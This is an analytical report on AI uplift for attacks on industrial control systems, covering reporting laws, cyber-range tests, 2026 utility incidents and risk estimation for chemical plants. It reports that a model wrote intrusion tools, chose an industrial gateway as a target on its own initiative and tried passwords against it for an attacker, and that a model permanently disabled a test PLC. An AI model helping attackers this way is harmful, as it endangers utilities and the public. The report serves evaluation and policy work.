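- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

A developer must report a single death, even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. A power cut of a few hours may not count as irreversible, but the cyberattack that caused it could still trigger the five-day reporting deadline.

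The EU rules have been enforceable since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Just before that date, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The request shows that the Commission is using its powers, but it doesn't show that the Commission has checked anyone's scenarios for a chemical plant.

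California's gap could spread, since SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The paper describes SB 53's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy, but the law can't do that for attacks that nobody has to report. SB 53 requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of the definitions that determine which models and companies it applies to, but not of its definition of catastrophic risk.

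### Whether other laws fill the gap

Hacking into a plant and killing people by releasing gas are already crimes in the United States and the EU, but these laws mainly punish the attacker. Criminal liability for helping with an attack usually requires knowledge or intent, which a company offering a general chatbot would rarely have.

Other laws put duties on the plant. EU rules require many chemical manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks and require sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to prevent major accidents. In California, according to a State Assembly analysis of SB 883, a bill on chemical facilities, its author argued that existing law had "significant gaps" in emergency planning and in what nearby communities could find out. Better rules for plants would limit the damage from an attack however the attacker learned to carry it out, but they wouldn't require an AI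 developer to test whether its model could help with one.

Victims might sue the developer for negligence. The RAISE Act preserves existing rights to sue but creates no new ones, and it lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. In the test scenario, the developer could point to the attacker and perhaps to the plant's poor security. The victims would have to show that the model's help made a difference, which would be hard if the attacker also had textbooks and the plant's drawings.

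## Testing whether a model can help attack industrial systems

Experiments can partly answer whether a model's help would make a difference to an attack on a plant. Several organisations ran relevant tests in 2025 and 2026, but they defined success differently. Some required a model to reach or take over industrial equipment, while others required only a convincing plan. Very few tests measured a physical effect, and a good score at reaching equipment or planning doesn't show that a model could help someone damage a plant.

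### The Cooling Tower range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built two cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, focuses on OT.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not finish the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the range's IT sections, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT.

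In May, AISI published results for a later saved version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. It also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3.

AISI doesn't say how the newer version solved Cooling Tower. It must have got past the IT obstacle that stopped the April version, and then completed the OT part. But the April version may already have had the skills for the OT part, in which case better hacking of ordinary computers would explain the whole improvement. The newer version's higher score on The Last Ones makes this plausible. AISI could find out by starting some attempts inside the control network.

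Ten attempts is also a small number. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's ranges are small, undefended networks, and the model starts with access to them and is not penalised for setting off alerts. However, AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and thinks performance would have kept improving with more. A patient attacker with enough money could exceed that limit.

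Neither of AISI's posts describes the physical process in Cooling Tower or specifies whether a safety instrumented system protects it. A completed run therefore shows that a model can carry an attack from an initial foothold to the end of an industrial range, but not that the model could have wrecked a well-protected plant.

#### Newer models

The May result is probably a lower limit on what the best models can do at the end of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes it as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. AISI tested Mythos 5 too, but did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

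AISI's other tests also suggest rapid progress. It measures how long a hacking task can be, in the time a human would need, for a model to complete it 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. But these tasks test skills such as breaking into websites and working out how a program functions. The trend is therefore good evidence about the early steps of an attack on a plant, but it provides little evidence about how well a model understands refrigeration or reactor cooling.

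### Taking over a controller

Attackers often control a PLC with the manufacturer's software. Help Net Security points out that sending commands to a PLC has been easy for years. It is harder to exploit a flaw in the PLC and run new code on it, but this can give an attacker more control than the normal commands allow.

The security company Forescout tested whether AI could help with the more difficult method. It had a working attack on one PLC from earlier research and wanted to adapt it to a similar PLC with the same flaw. A researcher worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which could run analysis software and try its attacks on a real PLC.

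Claude crashed the device, but getting it to run chosen code took much longer. One session produced an attack that didn't work, and in others Claude filled its context window before finding the problem. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the version of Claude Opus 4.6 with a larger context window. They also pointed it to the flaw and told it to ask for help when unsure. Claude eventually worked out why its code kept failing. It then took only 12 minutes to go from code that did nothing to two versions that made the PLC send messages over the network.

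The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in usage fees. The researchers then asked Claude to build a program to control the PLC remotely. One of its attempts wrote to the wrong part of the memory and permanently disabled the device.

Forescout accepts that, for now, the same researcher could have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI, and without losing the PLC. The uplift for that expert was therefore probably zero or negative. This is the company's judgement, since nobody did the same job without Claude for comparison. A beginner would have had more to gain from Claude's knowledge but could not have corrected its mistakes.

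Jones (2026) covered the study on 1 September in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, with a summary about PLCs used by water utilities. The summary correctly identifies the type of device, but Forescout describes no pump, tank or safety system connected to the PLC. The code that worked only made the PLC send network messages. In a real attack, someone would still have to decide what the code should make the plant do.

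Forescout sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat, but it put the limits of its result in the first line of its findings, which makes the study more believable. The result may already be out of date, because a stronger model might need less help from an expert. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview.

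#### Contests and simulated networks

Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* describes a capture-the-flag contest with puzzles based on energy, water, manufacturing and transport systems. Contestants worked with industrial protocols, device firmware, PLCs and operators' displays. The company's AI system, CAI, finished in the top ten. This result is better evidence of skill with industrial equipment than a benchmark about web browsers and, unlike most benchmarks, it allows a comparison with human competitors.

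The comparison was with people who enter industrial hacking contests, though, so it doesn't show how much a beginner would gain from the system. A contestant might also solve a puzzle about a water plant's network without knowing what would happen if its pumps stopped.

An older simulation covered the ordinary computers that attackers usually pass through to reach industrial equipment. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of ready-made attack tools as part of its work on defending critical infrastructure. When a tool for getting around a Windows security feature failed, Claude switched to another known method. This flexibility matters in a plant, where equipment varies from site to site, but the result doesn't show that Claude could improvise with an old control system, which is much less well documented than office software.

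### Planning an attack on paper

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a much larger study, published by the security company Frenos in October 2026. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to put together the steps to achieve a given objective.

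Three models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 per cent.

These figures are compatible only if the three most successful models are separate from the three that Frenos calls frontier models. Sabin also calls the most successful group top-tier frontier models, which makes the labels confusing. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders can't check whether the two groups differ in age, size or something else.

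Chance can't explain the difference. If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model had 252, and random variation would usually change a score of 31.9 per cent by no more than about six percentage points. Refusals might explain some of it. A model that refused to plan an attack would presumably fail the test, even if it was capable of planning one. A low score could then reflect good safeguards rather than a lack of ability, which would help explain why a downloadable model outscored three frontier ones. A useful report would list refusals separately from bad plans.

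The results show that some models can turn information about a target into a plan that meets Frenos's standard, which is a narrower claim than Sabin's headline about hacking power and water systems. Nobody had to carry out the plans, and a convincing plan can depend on things that don't exist at the plant, as the ZionSiphon malware did.

A plan could still help an attacker who checked it against the plant's drawings and corrected it. Frenos also used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told reporters that better supporting software could have improved the results. The study may therefore underestimate how well models plan, though planning is only part of an attack. Frenos sells security to industrial companies, which is another reason to want the models' names and the grading rules before relying on the 90 per cent figure.

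### Moving real equipment

The consulting firm Booz Allen came closest to measuring a physical effect. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes the firm's tests of AI agents in an isolated industrial lab, where the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They changed approach when blocked and moved physical equipment.

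This is strong evidence that moving from an outer network to industrial equipment no longer has to be slow. The group behind Triton took almost a year to make a similar move at its second victim. The setting may explain part of the difference, since a real plant is usually larger than a lab and an intruder there has reason to avoid detection.

Moving equipment is still different from destroying it. Operators open valves and start motors every day, as the plant's designers intended. An attacker who wants to cause a toxic release has to find a movement that the plant can't tolerate and the safety system won't reverse. The lab result would be much more worrying if the agents found such a movement themselves than if the scenario told them what to move.

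A perfect score also hides the limits of the agents' abilities. Scenarios hard enough that the agents failed some of them would better show what obstacles attackers still face. Booz Allen sells a product for disrupting autonomous attacks and promoted it alongside the findings. An independent group should repeat the test, though this commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong.

### What these tests leave out

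The table compares the tests that involved industrial systems. "Unclear" means that the published descriptions don't settle the point.

| Test | Starting point | What counted as success | Did it test process knowledge? | Was there a safety system to overcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Access to a small, undefended network | Finishing the range | Unclear | Unclear |
| Forescout, PLC study | A working attack on a similar PLC, and expert help | Running chosen code on one PLC | No | No |
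| Alias Robotics, contest | Separate puzzles | Solving the puzzles | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sabin, on Frenos | Information about a target | A complete plan | Perhaps, but only on paper | No; nobody carried out the plans |
| Townsend, on Booz Allen | A compromised device at the network's edge | Meeting the objectives of eight scenarios | Unclear | Unclear |

The PLC study leaves out process knowledge and safety systems. The Frenos study might have rewarded a model for explaining how to get past a safety system, but nobody tested the explanation against a working safety system. The other studies don't give enough information for a reader to tell whether a successful model understood the process or just followed a path that the test's designers had prepared.

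Developers' system cards don't fill this gap. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has headings for capture-the-flag challenges, known software flaws, a cyber range and evaluations by outside organisations, but no heading refers to industrial control. The ability may still have been tested, because one of the outside evaluators was AISI, which has an industrial range. The published evidence for GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating, which came later, doesn't include an industrial test.

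*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project by Ho, evaluated four models on a web application and a simulated water-treatment control system. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Ho's pilot benchmark is unusual because it rewards models for keeping the system available and managing the risk to its operation, as well as for useful findings.

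To avoid disrupting a plant, a tester needs some idea of what would disrupt it, so this benchmark comes closer to measuring process knowledge than one that only counts flaws. But how well a model avoids disruption doesn't measure its ability to cause damage. A model could keep the water running by touching very little of the system, or stop a pump by accident without knowing how to poison anyone.

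Accidental damage deserves more attention. Industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected commands, and Sabin notes that even a failed attack could interrupt an essential service. For example, if the PLC that Claude disabled had been running a process, the failed attempt might have stopped the process or left its operators without control. A test that records only whether the attacker achieved the goal would count such an attempt as a harmless failure.

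Thapa and colleagues find a similar mismatch in research on AI security generally. Researchers often assume a controlled environment and an offline test, while infrastructure operators have to keep old equipment running and may have little time to intervene. In a simulated attack, the plant should therefore keep running while the attacker works, because a reaction continues while a model analyzes it, and a change that is harmless at low pressure may be dangerous an hour later, once the pressure has risen.

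### What an adequate test would contain

The test scenario involves a person with no plant experience. Testing an AI agent on its own can show that help is available, but not whether a beginner would ask for it, understand it and notice when it was wrong. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* examines beginners' access to hacking skills in general. Testing the same issue for a chemical plant would take an experiment with people, a realistic plant and a comparison group.

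#### The plant

The researchers would need a simulated chemical process connected to real controllers. Simulating the chemicals lets them test explosions and gas leaks without hurting anyone, while using real controllers keeps the awkward details that Claude failed to handle in the PLC study. The plant should have its own safety instrumented system, relief valves and alarms. Someone should act as the operator, because people can notice a strange reading or close a valve by hand.

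The simulation has to stay accurate when the process leaves its normal range, because that is when the damage happens. That accuracy may be the hardest part to build. A simplified model of a reactor could mislead researchers just as empty centrifuges would have misled Stuxnet's developers. Process engineers should check the simulation against data from past accidents before anyone attacks it.

RAND recommends that cyber tests include active defenders. They also matter in tests on industrial systems, because an attacker who can try every valve unnoticed has an easier job than one who must succeed before the staff disconnect the network. Some attempts could run without defenders to show how much of the protection comes from the plant's design and how much from the people watching it.

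The researchers should also restore the plant after every attempt. RAND saw one model benefit from progress another model had made on the same target. Without a reset, a later participant could get credit for an earlier one's work.

#### The participants

Useful participants would include both complete beginners and experienced hackers who have never worked in a plant. The beginners match the test scenario, while the hackers resemble many of the intruders who reach real controllers and then do little. The hackers could gain more from a model because they can already manage the first steps and mainly lack knowledge of the industrial process.

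The researchers would randomly assign people from each group to work with or without the model. Everyone would get the same amount of time, the same plant drawings, and access to textbooks and a search engine. Some people in each group could instead use an older or freely downloadable model, since developers measure uplift against different baselines.

Some participants should begin outside the network and others with access to the control system. If everyone started outside, most beginners might fail to get in, and the test wouldn't measure process knowledge. Mythos Preview's first attempt at Cooling Tower had this problem.

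Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose the model raised beginners' success rate from 2 to 10 per cent, as in the earlier example of uplift. The researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A small study in which everyone failed would be weak reassurance. With ten participants, the true success rate could still be as high as one in four.

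#### The model

The participants should use versions of the model with and without its safeguards. The version without them shows what the model could contribute if someone stole its weights or got around the protections, while the version with them shows what an ordinary user could get. The researchers should record every refusal and note whether the participant got the same information by rephrasing the question as a student or maintenance engineer might.

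A developer could then tell whether a good result came from a lack of ability or from effective safeguards. In either case, the developer would need to test the model again when it improves, but a result that depends on safeguards would also need checking whenever someone finds a new way around them.

#### The outcome

Physical damage should be the main measure. The researchers could record how much toxic gas escaped, whether equipment exceeded the limits at which it would break, and how long the plant was out of service. They should set the levels that count as damage before the experiment starts. Otherwise they might be tempted to count an alarm as a successful attack, or to dismiss a small leak as a failed one.

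Evaluators should also record how far each participant got, since complete attacks may be too rare to show clearly whether the model helps. Suppose nobody caused a release, but participants with the model were much more likely to identify the right valve and see that the safety system would have to be dealt with first. That would be evidence of uplift in process knowledge, even though the remaining protections had worked. Evaluators should record accidental damage separately.

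#### Cost and speed

An experiment like this would be expensive and might not finish before the model was out of date. AISI found a large improvement between two versions of Mythos Preview within weeks. A developer can't recruit several hundred people for every new version.

A developer could run the full experiment occasionally and use faster tests in between. For example, process engineers could write questions about an invented plant's drawings and grade the model's answers, including whether it recognised what the safety system would do. An AI agent could also attack the simulated plant hundreds of times, at a much lower cost than a study with people. The full experiment would show whether beginners do more damage with models that score high on these tests. Until someone has checked that, the developer should treat a high score as a reason to investigate further and a low score as only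 weak evidence of safety.

The test itself carries some risk because it trains people and agents to attack a plant. The plant should be fictional, the network should have no connection to live equipment, and the published report should leave out the methods that worked. eWeek reports that Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations in 2026 after an incident that it attributed partly to failures in security controls. An industrial test range with real controllers would need at least as much isolation as those evaluations.

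## What AI contributed to attacks on utilities in 2026

Booz Allen's AI agents took about 16 minutes to get from the edge of a lab network to its control network. In January 2026, an intruder tried a similar move at a real water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, with the help of two companies' AI models, and failed. Six months later, attackers disrupted water systems across the United States using methods simple enough not to require AI.

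### The Monterrey intrusion

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. Help Net Security counts nine bodies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 plus the water utility. In late February, Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign. It asked Dragos to help with the part that concerned the utility.

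According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, this material included more than 350 files, mostly attack scripts that AI had written. Claude, Anthropic's model, planned much of the intrusion and wrote the tools. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The main tool Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long and combined 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. Claude also built a tool for controlling the computers the attacker had broken into, and developed it from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

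The attacker wanted data and had shown no interest in industrial equipment or real knowledge of it. After breaking into the utility's office network, the attacker asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between control equipment and office systems. Staff could also use the gateway to monitor and control equipment from a web page.

Nobody had told Claude to look for OT, but it identified the gateway's purpose and classified the gateway as a valuable target because it probably led to the utility's operations. It also found that the login page required only a password. According to Dragos, this happened within hours of the attacker entering the office network, and a person working by hand would usually have needed much longer.

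Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, which Help Net Security attributes to the utility's decent password habits. Dragos found no sign that the attacker got past the gateway.

Accounts differ slightly on how much Claude did on its own. Dragos emphasises that Claude analysed the gateway independently, while Help Net Security reports that the attacker instructed it to attack. Both can be true if Claude chose the target and a person approved it. An attack like this would probably fall outside the cyberattack clause of California's SB 53, however much harm it did, because a person was supervising the model.

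Claude did much of the work on the first of the five steps in an attack on a plant, moving through the office network. It also tried to reach the controllers, the second step, but never got to the physical process, so the case can't show whether Claude would have known what to do with the utility's pumps.

#### What Dragos concluded

Dragos concluded that current AI models offer no novel capabilities specific to industrial systems, but make OT more visible to attackers who are already inside an office network. A model can still give an attacker uplift without offering a novel capability. An industrial specialist would have recognised the gateway at once, and anyone who thought to look it up could have found an explanation with a search engine. This attacker apparently would not have recognised it or looked it up, so Claude probably gave them real uplift in finding a target.

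Dragos also argues that preventive measures such as passwords are no longer enough, and that utilities need to monitor their industrial networks. That may be right, but Dragos sells such monitoring, and a decent password was enough in Monterrey.

The conclusion about current models is also out of date. The attacker used models that were available by February 2026. By May, a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the UK AI Security Institute's Cooling Tower range. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the water sector's information-sharing organisation, described AI-enabled attacks as not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated. It based that description on the same intrusion, so the description also reflects only models available by February.

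#### The developers' policies

Dragos' account doesn't cover how Anthropic or OpenAI responded, including whether either company closed accounts or changed its safeguards, and under which policy. It does show that any safeguards in place did not stop Claude from writing the tools.

Neither company's main framework fitted the case well. At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed sophisticated destructive cyberattacks as a concern, and guessing passwords to steal data is neither sophisticated nor destructive. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Claude automated a good deal of the attack, but OpenAI's framework applies only to OpenAI's models, which had the smaller role.

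The closest match is the lowest cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers material help with live operations that use known methods. OpenAI published the framework in May, four months after the attempt on the gateway.

### The attacks on US water systems

Between 26 and 28 July 2026, several Minnesota towns told residents about problems at their water plants. Maple Plain declared a brief state of emergency (OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). Clayton County, outside Atlanta, briefly advised residents to boil their water after a pump station failed overnight. A count by CSIS, a Washington think tank, included 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan and three in Georgia (reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure*, 2026). By 4 August the attacks had reached at least 12 states (Axios' *Cyberattacks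 target water systems in at least 12 states*, 2026).

In late August CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July. The most common targets were programmable logic controllers connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The headline refers to utilities, but CISA counted systems. A utility may own several, and a targeted system may have kept working.

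#### How the attackers caused the disruption

The best account of the method is a 30 July notice from the FBI and EPA, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers reached PLCs over the internet and changed the devices' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor the equipment and sometimes couldn't control it. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, which explains the boil-water notices.

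The harm depended on what each PLC did and whether staff could run the equipment by hand. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* quotes CISA as saying that some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period. Officials found no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

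An attacker who gets into an exposed PLC has already reached the controller, so the first two steps of an attack become one. The third step, understanding the process, was hardly necessary, because disconnecting the controller of a pump or a water tower may cause a loss of pressure even if the attacker doesn't know what the device does. At least one organisation found altered control programs at several sites, which may have taken more understanding, but the FBI and EPA don't describe what the changes would have done.

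The notice doesn't mention AI. Alec Davison, an analyst at WaterISAC, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the attackers used unsophisticated tactics, often against PLCs with weak passwords or none.

The FBI and EPA say outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked at one utility could work at the next. That is a simpler explanation than AI for how the attackers hit so many towns within days, though AI might still explain the speed.

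The attackers may have used AI despite the lack of evidence for it. Investigators can't tell from a changed password whether AI helped someone work out how to change it, and in Monterrey they learned of Claude's role because they had the attacker's files. But the disruption itself took so little skill that AI can't have been essential to it.

#### Was it Iran?

US agencies attributed earlier attacks on PLCs to Iranian-affiliated hackers in a joint advisory that EPA announced in April. But as of 13 August, no US agency had formally blamed Iran for the July wave, according to GZERO Media (2026), and CISA's later announcement did not name anyone.

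CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S. Water Sector and the Iran Question* argues that all signs point to Iran. It cites Iran's long record of attacking water systems in Israel and the United States, and its habit of publicising and exaggerating its attacks. This is reasonable evidence about the campaign as a whole, but a copycat could also target water systems and publicise and exaggerate the results. The security company LevelBlue saw at least two closely related sets of activity and noted that water systems in Canada had also attracted hacktivists and opportunists.

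The case against Iran became stronger on 30 November with a report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes a sustained campaign by CyberAv3ngers against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. Unit 42 reports that the group has moved from defacing screens, as it did in 2023, to manipulating safety controls.

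ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises how the group rented servers across Europe, loaded them with manufacturers' own engineering software and gradually added support for more brands of equipment. It used no malware. The activity that Unit 42 confirmed from network data took place in November 2025 and March 2026. This shows that the group was well prepared by July, but doesn't prove that it carried out each of the July attacks. Iran was probably behind much of the campaign, but the public evidence doesn't establish who attacked any particular town.

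### The advisory on Siemens controllers

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A), published by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA on 19 August 2026, makes the clearest official claim about AI. It warns that hackers are using AI to write attack scripts for Siemens PLCs and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts rely on public information and known weaknesses. The activity is closer to the test scenario than anything in the water campaign because it targets sectors including water, energy and chemicals, and devices including safety controllers.

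The agencies assess that the hackers are studying their targets and preparing to cause disruption later. They don't report any loss of control at a plant. They also don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts, or name a group or a country. The advisory doesn't name a model either, so readers can't tell from it which developer's policy applied.

According to the agencies, AI helped with the first two steps. The scripts can also copy data and control programs from a PLC. A model could help an attacker interpret these as part of the third step, but the agencies don't report that anyone used one this way. They also claim that AI has dramatically cut the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts, but they give no measurements. Forescout's experience with Claude may not contradict this claim, because its task was harder than writing the scripts in the advisory, which mostly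 build on existing tools for communicating with a PLC.

#### Does the advisory describe the water campaign?

The AI-generated scripts were for Siemens PLCs, but as of 30 July the FBI had seen the disruptive behaviour in the attacks on water systems only on two models made by Rockwell Automation. Press reports tended to conflate the Siemens activity with those attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) called the two "likely linked". Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, wrote that the AI-generated script targeted a device that had played a key role in the water attacks, which is true of PLCs in general.

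There is some reason to suspect that the same people disrupted Rockwell devices in July while preparing attacks on Siemens ones. On 22 July the agencies added Siemens and Schneider Electric devices to their earlier advisory on Iranian-affiliated hackers, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*. So hackers whom the government linked to Iran were attacking Siemens PLCs shortly before the August warning. But the August advisory doesn't mention Iran or the July disruptions, and it describes the Siemens threat as one part of a wider problem. Two separate groups may have been responsible. Even if one group did both, the use of AI in the preparations wouldn't show that AI was used in the disruptions.

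### The British power plant

On 22 August the *Telegraph* reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, leading to a four-day shutdown around the time the US water attacks began. It said the attack did not affect Britain's wider power supply. Sabin relayed the report and noted that the type of plant and the devices the hackers reached were still unknown.

Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents. Unit 42 later included British energy organisations among CyberAv3ngers' targets. This makes the *Telegraph*'s account more plausible, although hackers can target a company without shutting anything down.

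Who stopped the plant also matters. If the hackers stopped it by sending commands to the controllers, they got through at least the first two steps. If the staff shut it down as a precaution after finding an intruder, the attackers may never have reached the controllers. Sabin's article is about AI and critical infrastructure, but it offers no evidence that anyone used AI in the British attack, so there is no basis for crediting AI with any of the five steps.

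### Missing knowledge or missing passwords?

| Incident | Evidence of AI use | Steps AI helped with | Attribution | Physical effect | Did the effect need AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey, January | Strong: investigators have the scripts | Getting in; tried to reach the controllers | Unknown | None | No effect |
| US water systems, July and August | None public | None known | Probably Iran for much of it; not official | Lost pressure, flooding, manual operation | No |
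| Siemens PLCs, advisory of August | Stated by five agencies, without details | Getting in and reaching the controllers | None given | None reported | No effect reported |
| British power plant, reported in August | None public | None known | Iran, according to a newspaper | Reported four-day shutdown | Unknown |

Help Net Security argues that Monterrey is where AI started to supply the process knowledge that attackers have lacked, because the model could recognise an industrial gateway and explain its significance. It says the developers of the ZionSiphon malware couldn't have done this for themselves. This stretches the idea of process knowledge, which means knowing how the utility's pumps and tanks behave and what would damage them. Claude recognised a piece of software and inferred that it led somewhere important. Claude may well know a good deal about how pumps and tanks behave, but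 the attackers didn't get far enough to ask.

Help Net Security also reports that industrial companies are asking public models about their OT problems, and that Kaspersky expects attackers to benefit eventually from the expertise that builds up there. That depends partly on whether developers train their models on those conversations, and the 2026 incidents provide no evidence for or against the prediction.

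There is better evidence that AI supplies knowledge of equipment. Mueller told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or work through its manuals before attacking it. In Monterrey, Claude read the manual for the attackers, and the scripts in the Siemens advisory seem to have saved their users similar work. This is a smaller claim than Help Net Security's, but it matters because a model that writes code for specialised equipment well would remove the obstacle that stopped Triton.

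Exposed equipment and weak passwords could instead explain the results. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI makes the problem more urgent, but the main lesson is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. LevelBlue also notes that legitimate engineering tools, public information and insecure settings can be enough to disrupt a plant. Siemens, which worked with Unit 42 on its research, found no previously unknown flaws in its own industrial products, according to ThreatRoundup.

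Comparing Monterrey with the American towns favours this second reading. The Monterrey attacker had a capable model but couldn't get past a password. The attackers in the United States had no known help from AI, but they found PLCs with weak passwords or none and cut off water pressure. The attackers and their aims differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it does show that a model's help wasn't sufficient in Monterrey and probably wasn't necessary in the United States.

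But the second reading explains only the kind of harm that happened. It doesn't cover the test scenario, which takes more than disconnecting a controller. The 2026 attack closest to that scenario was on the Israeli food plant, and Help Net Security's account of it doesn't mention AI. If AI were already supplying process knowledge on a large scale, fewer attacks should end with a changed password and more should look like the one on the food plant.

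Exposed equipment will probably remain the easier route for some time. Local governments run most US water utilities, so security competes with schools and roads for money, as Axios notes. During the Biden administration, the EPA tried to require basic protections but withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court. As long as attackers can get attention by disconnecting a water tower, they have little reason to ask a model how to do something harder. If utilities take their PLCs off the internet, attackers will have to get through defended networks and will have fewer controllers to choose from. A model that can explain the controller they reach will then be more useful to them.

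## Estimating how severe a cyber-physical attack could be

The attacks on water utilities in 2026 fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the level at which several laws and company policies treat a harm as catastrophic. To judge whether an attack on a chemical plant could reach that level, a developer needs to estimate how often attacks would cause a release and how many people a release would kill. Chemical engineers have methods for estimating both, but they designed the one for frequency for accidents.

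### Layers of protection analysis

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is a way of deciding whether a plant has enough safeguards. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the steps. An engineer picks one hazard, such as an overheating reactor, and estimates how often something will start it. The engineer then lists the safeguards that could stop it and gives each one a probability of failing when needed, usually from standard tables. Multiplying the starting frequency by these probabilities gives the frequency of the accident. If the company can't tolerate that frequency, the plant needs another safeguard or fewer faults.

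Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a reactor's cooling fails once in 10 years. The operator fails to respond 1 time in 10, the safety instrumented system fails 1 time in 100, and the relief device also fails 1 time in 100. The frequency of a toxic release is then:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

The result is one release per million years, even though no single safeguard is especially reliable. It is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, so that a failure of the safety system, for example, doesn't make the operator more likely to fail too.

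### When one attacker controls several safeguards

Now suppose an attacker takes control of both the process and its safety system once per 100 years. The attacker deliberately causes the overheating, shows the operator normal readings and stops the safety system from acting. Only the relief device remains, so the release frequency is 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or one release in 10,000 years. That is a hundred times the accident rate, even though the attack is ten times rarer than the cooling fault.

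Across 1,000 such sites, this comes to 0.1 releases a year. If AI triples the number of successful attacks, the rate rises to 0.3 a year, or about one release every three years.

| Case | Starting events per site per year | Safeguards left | Releases per site | Releases per year at 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
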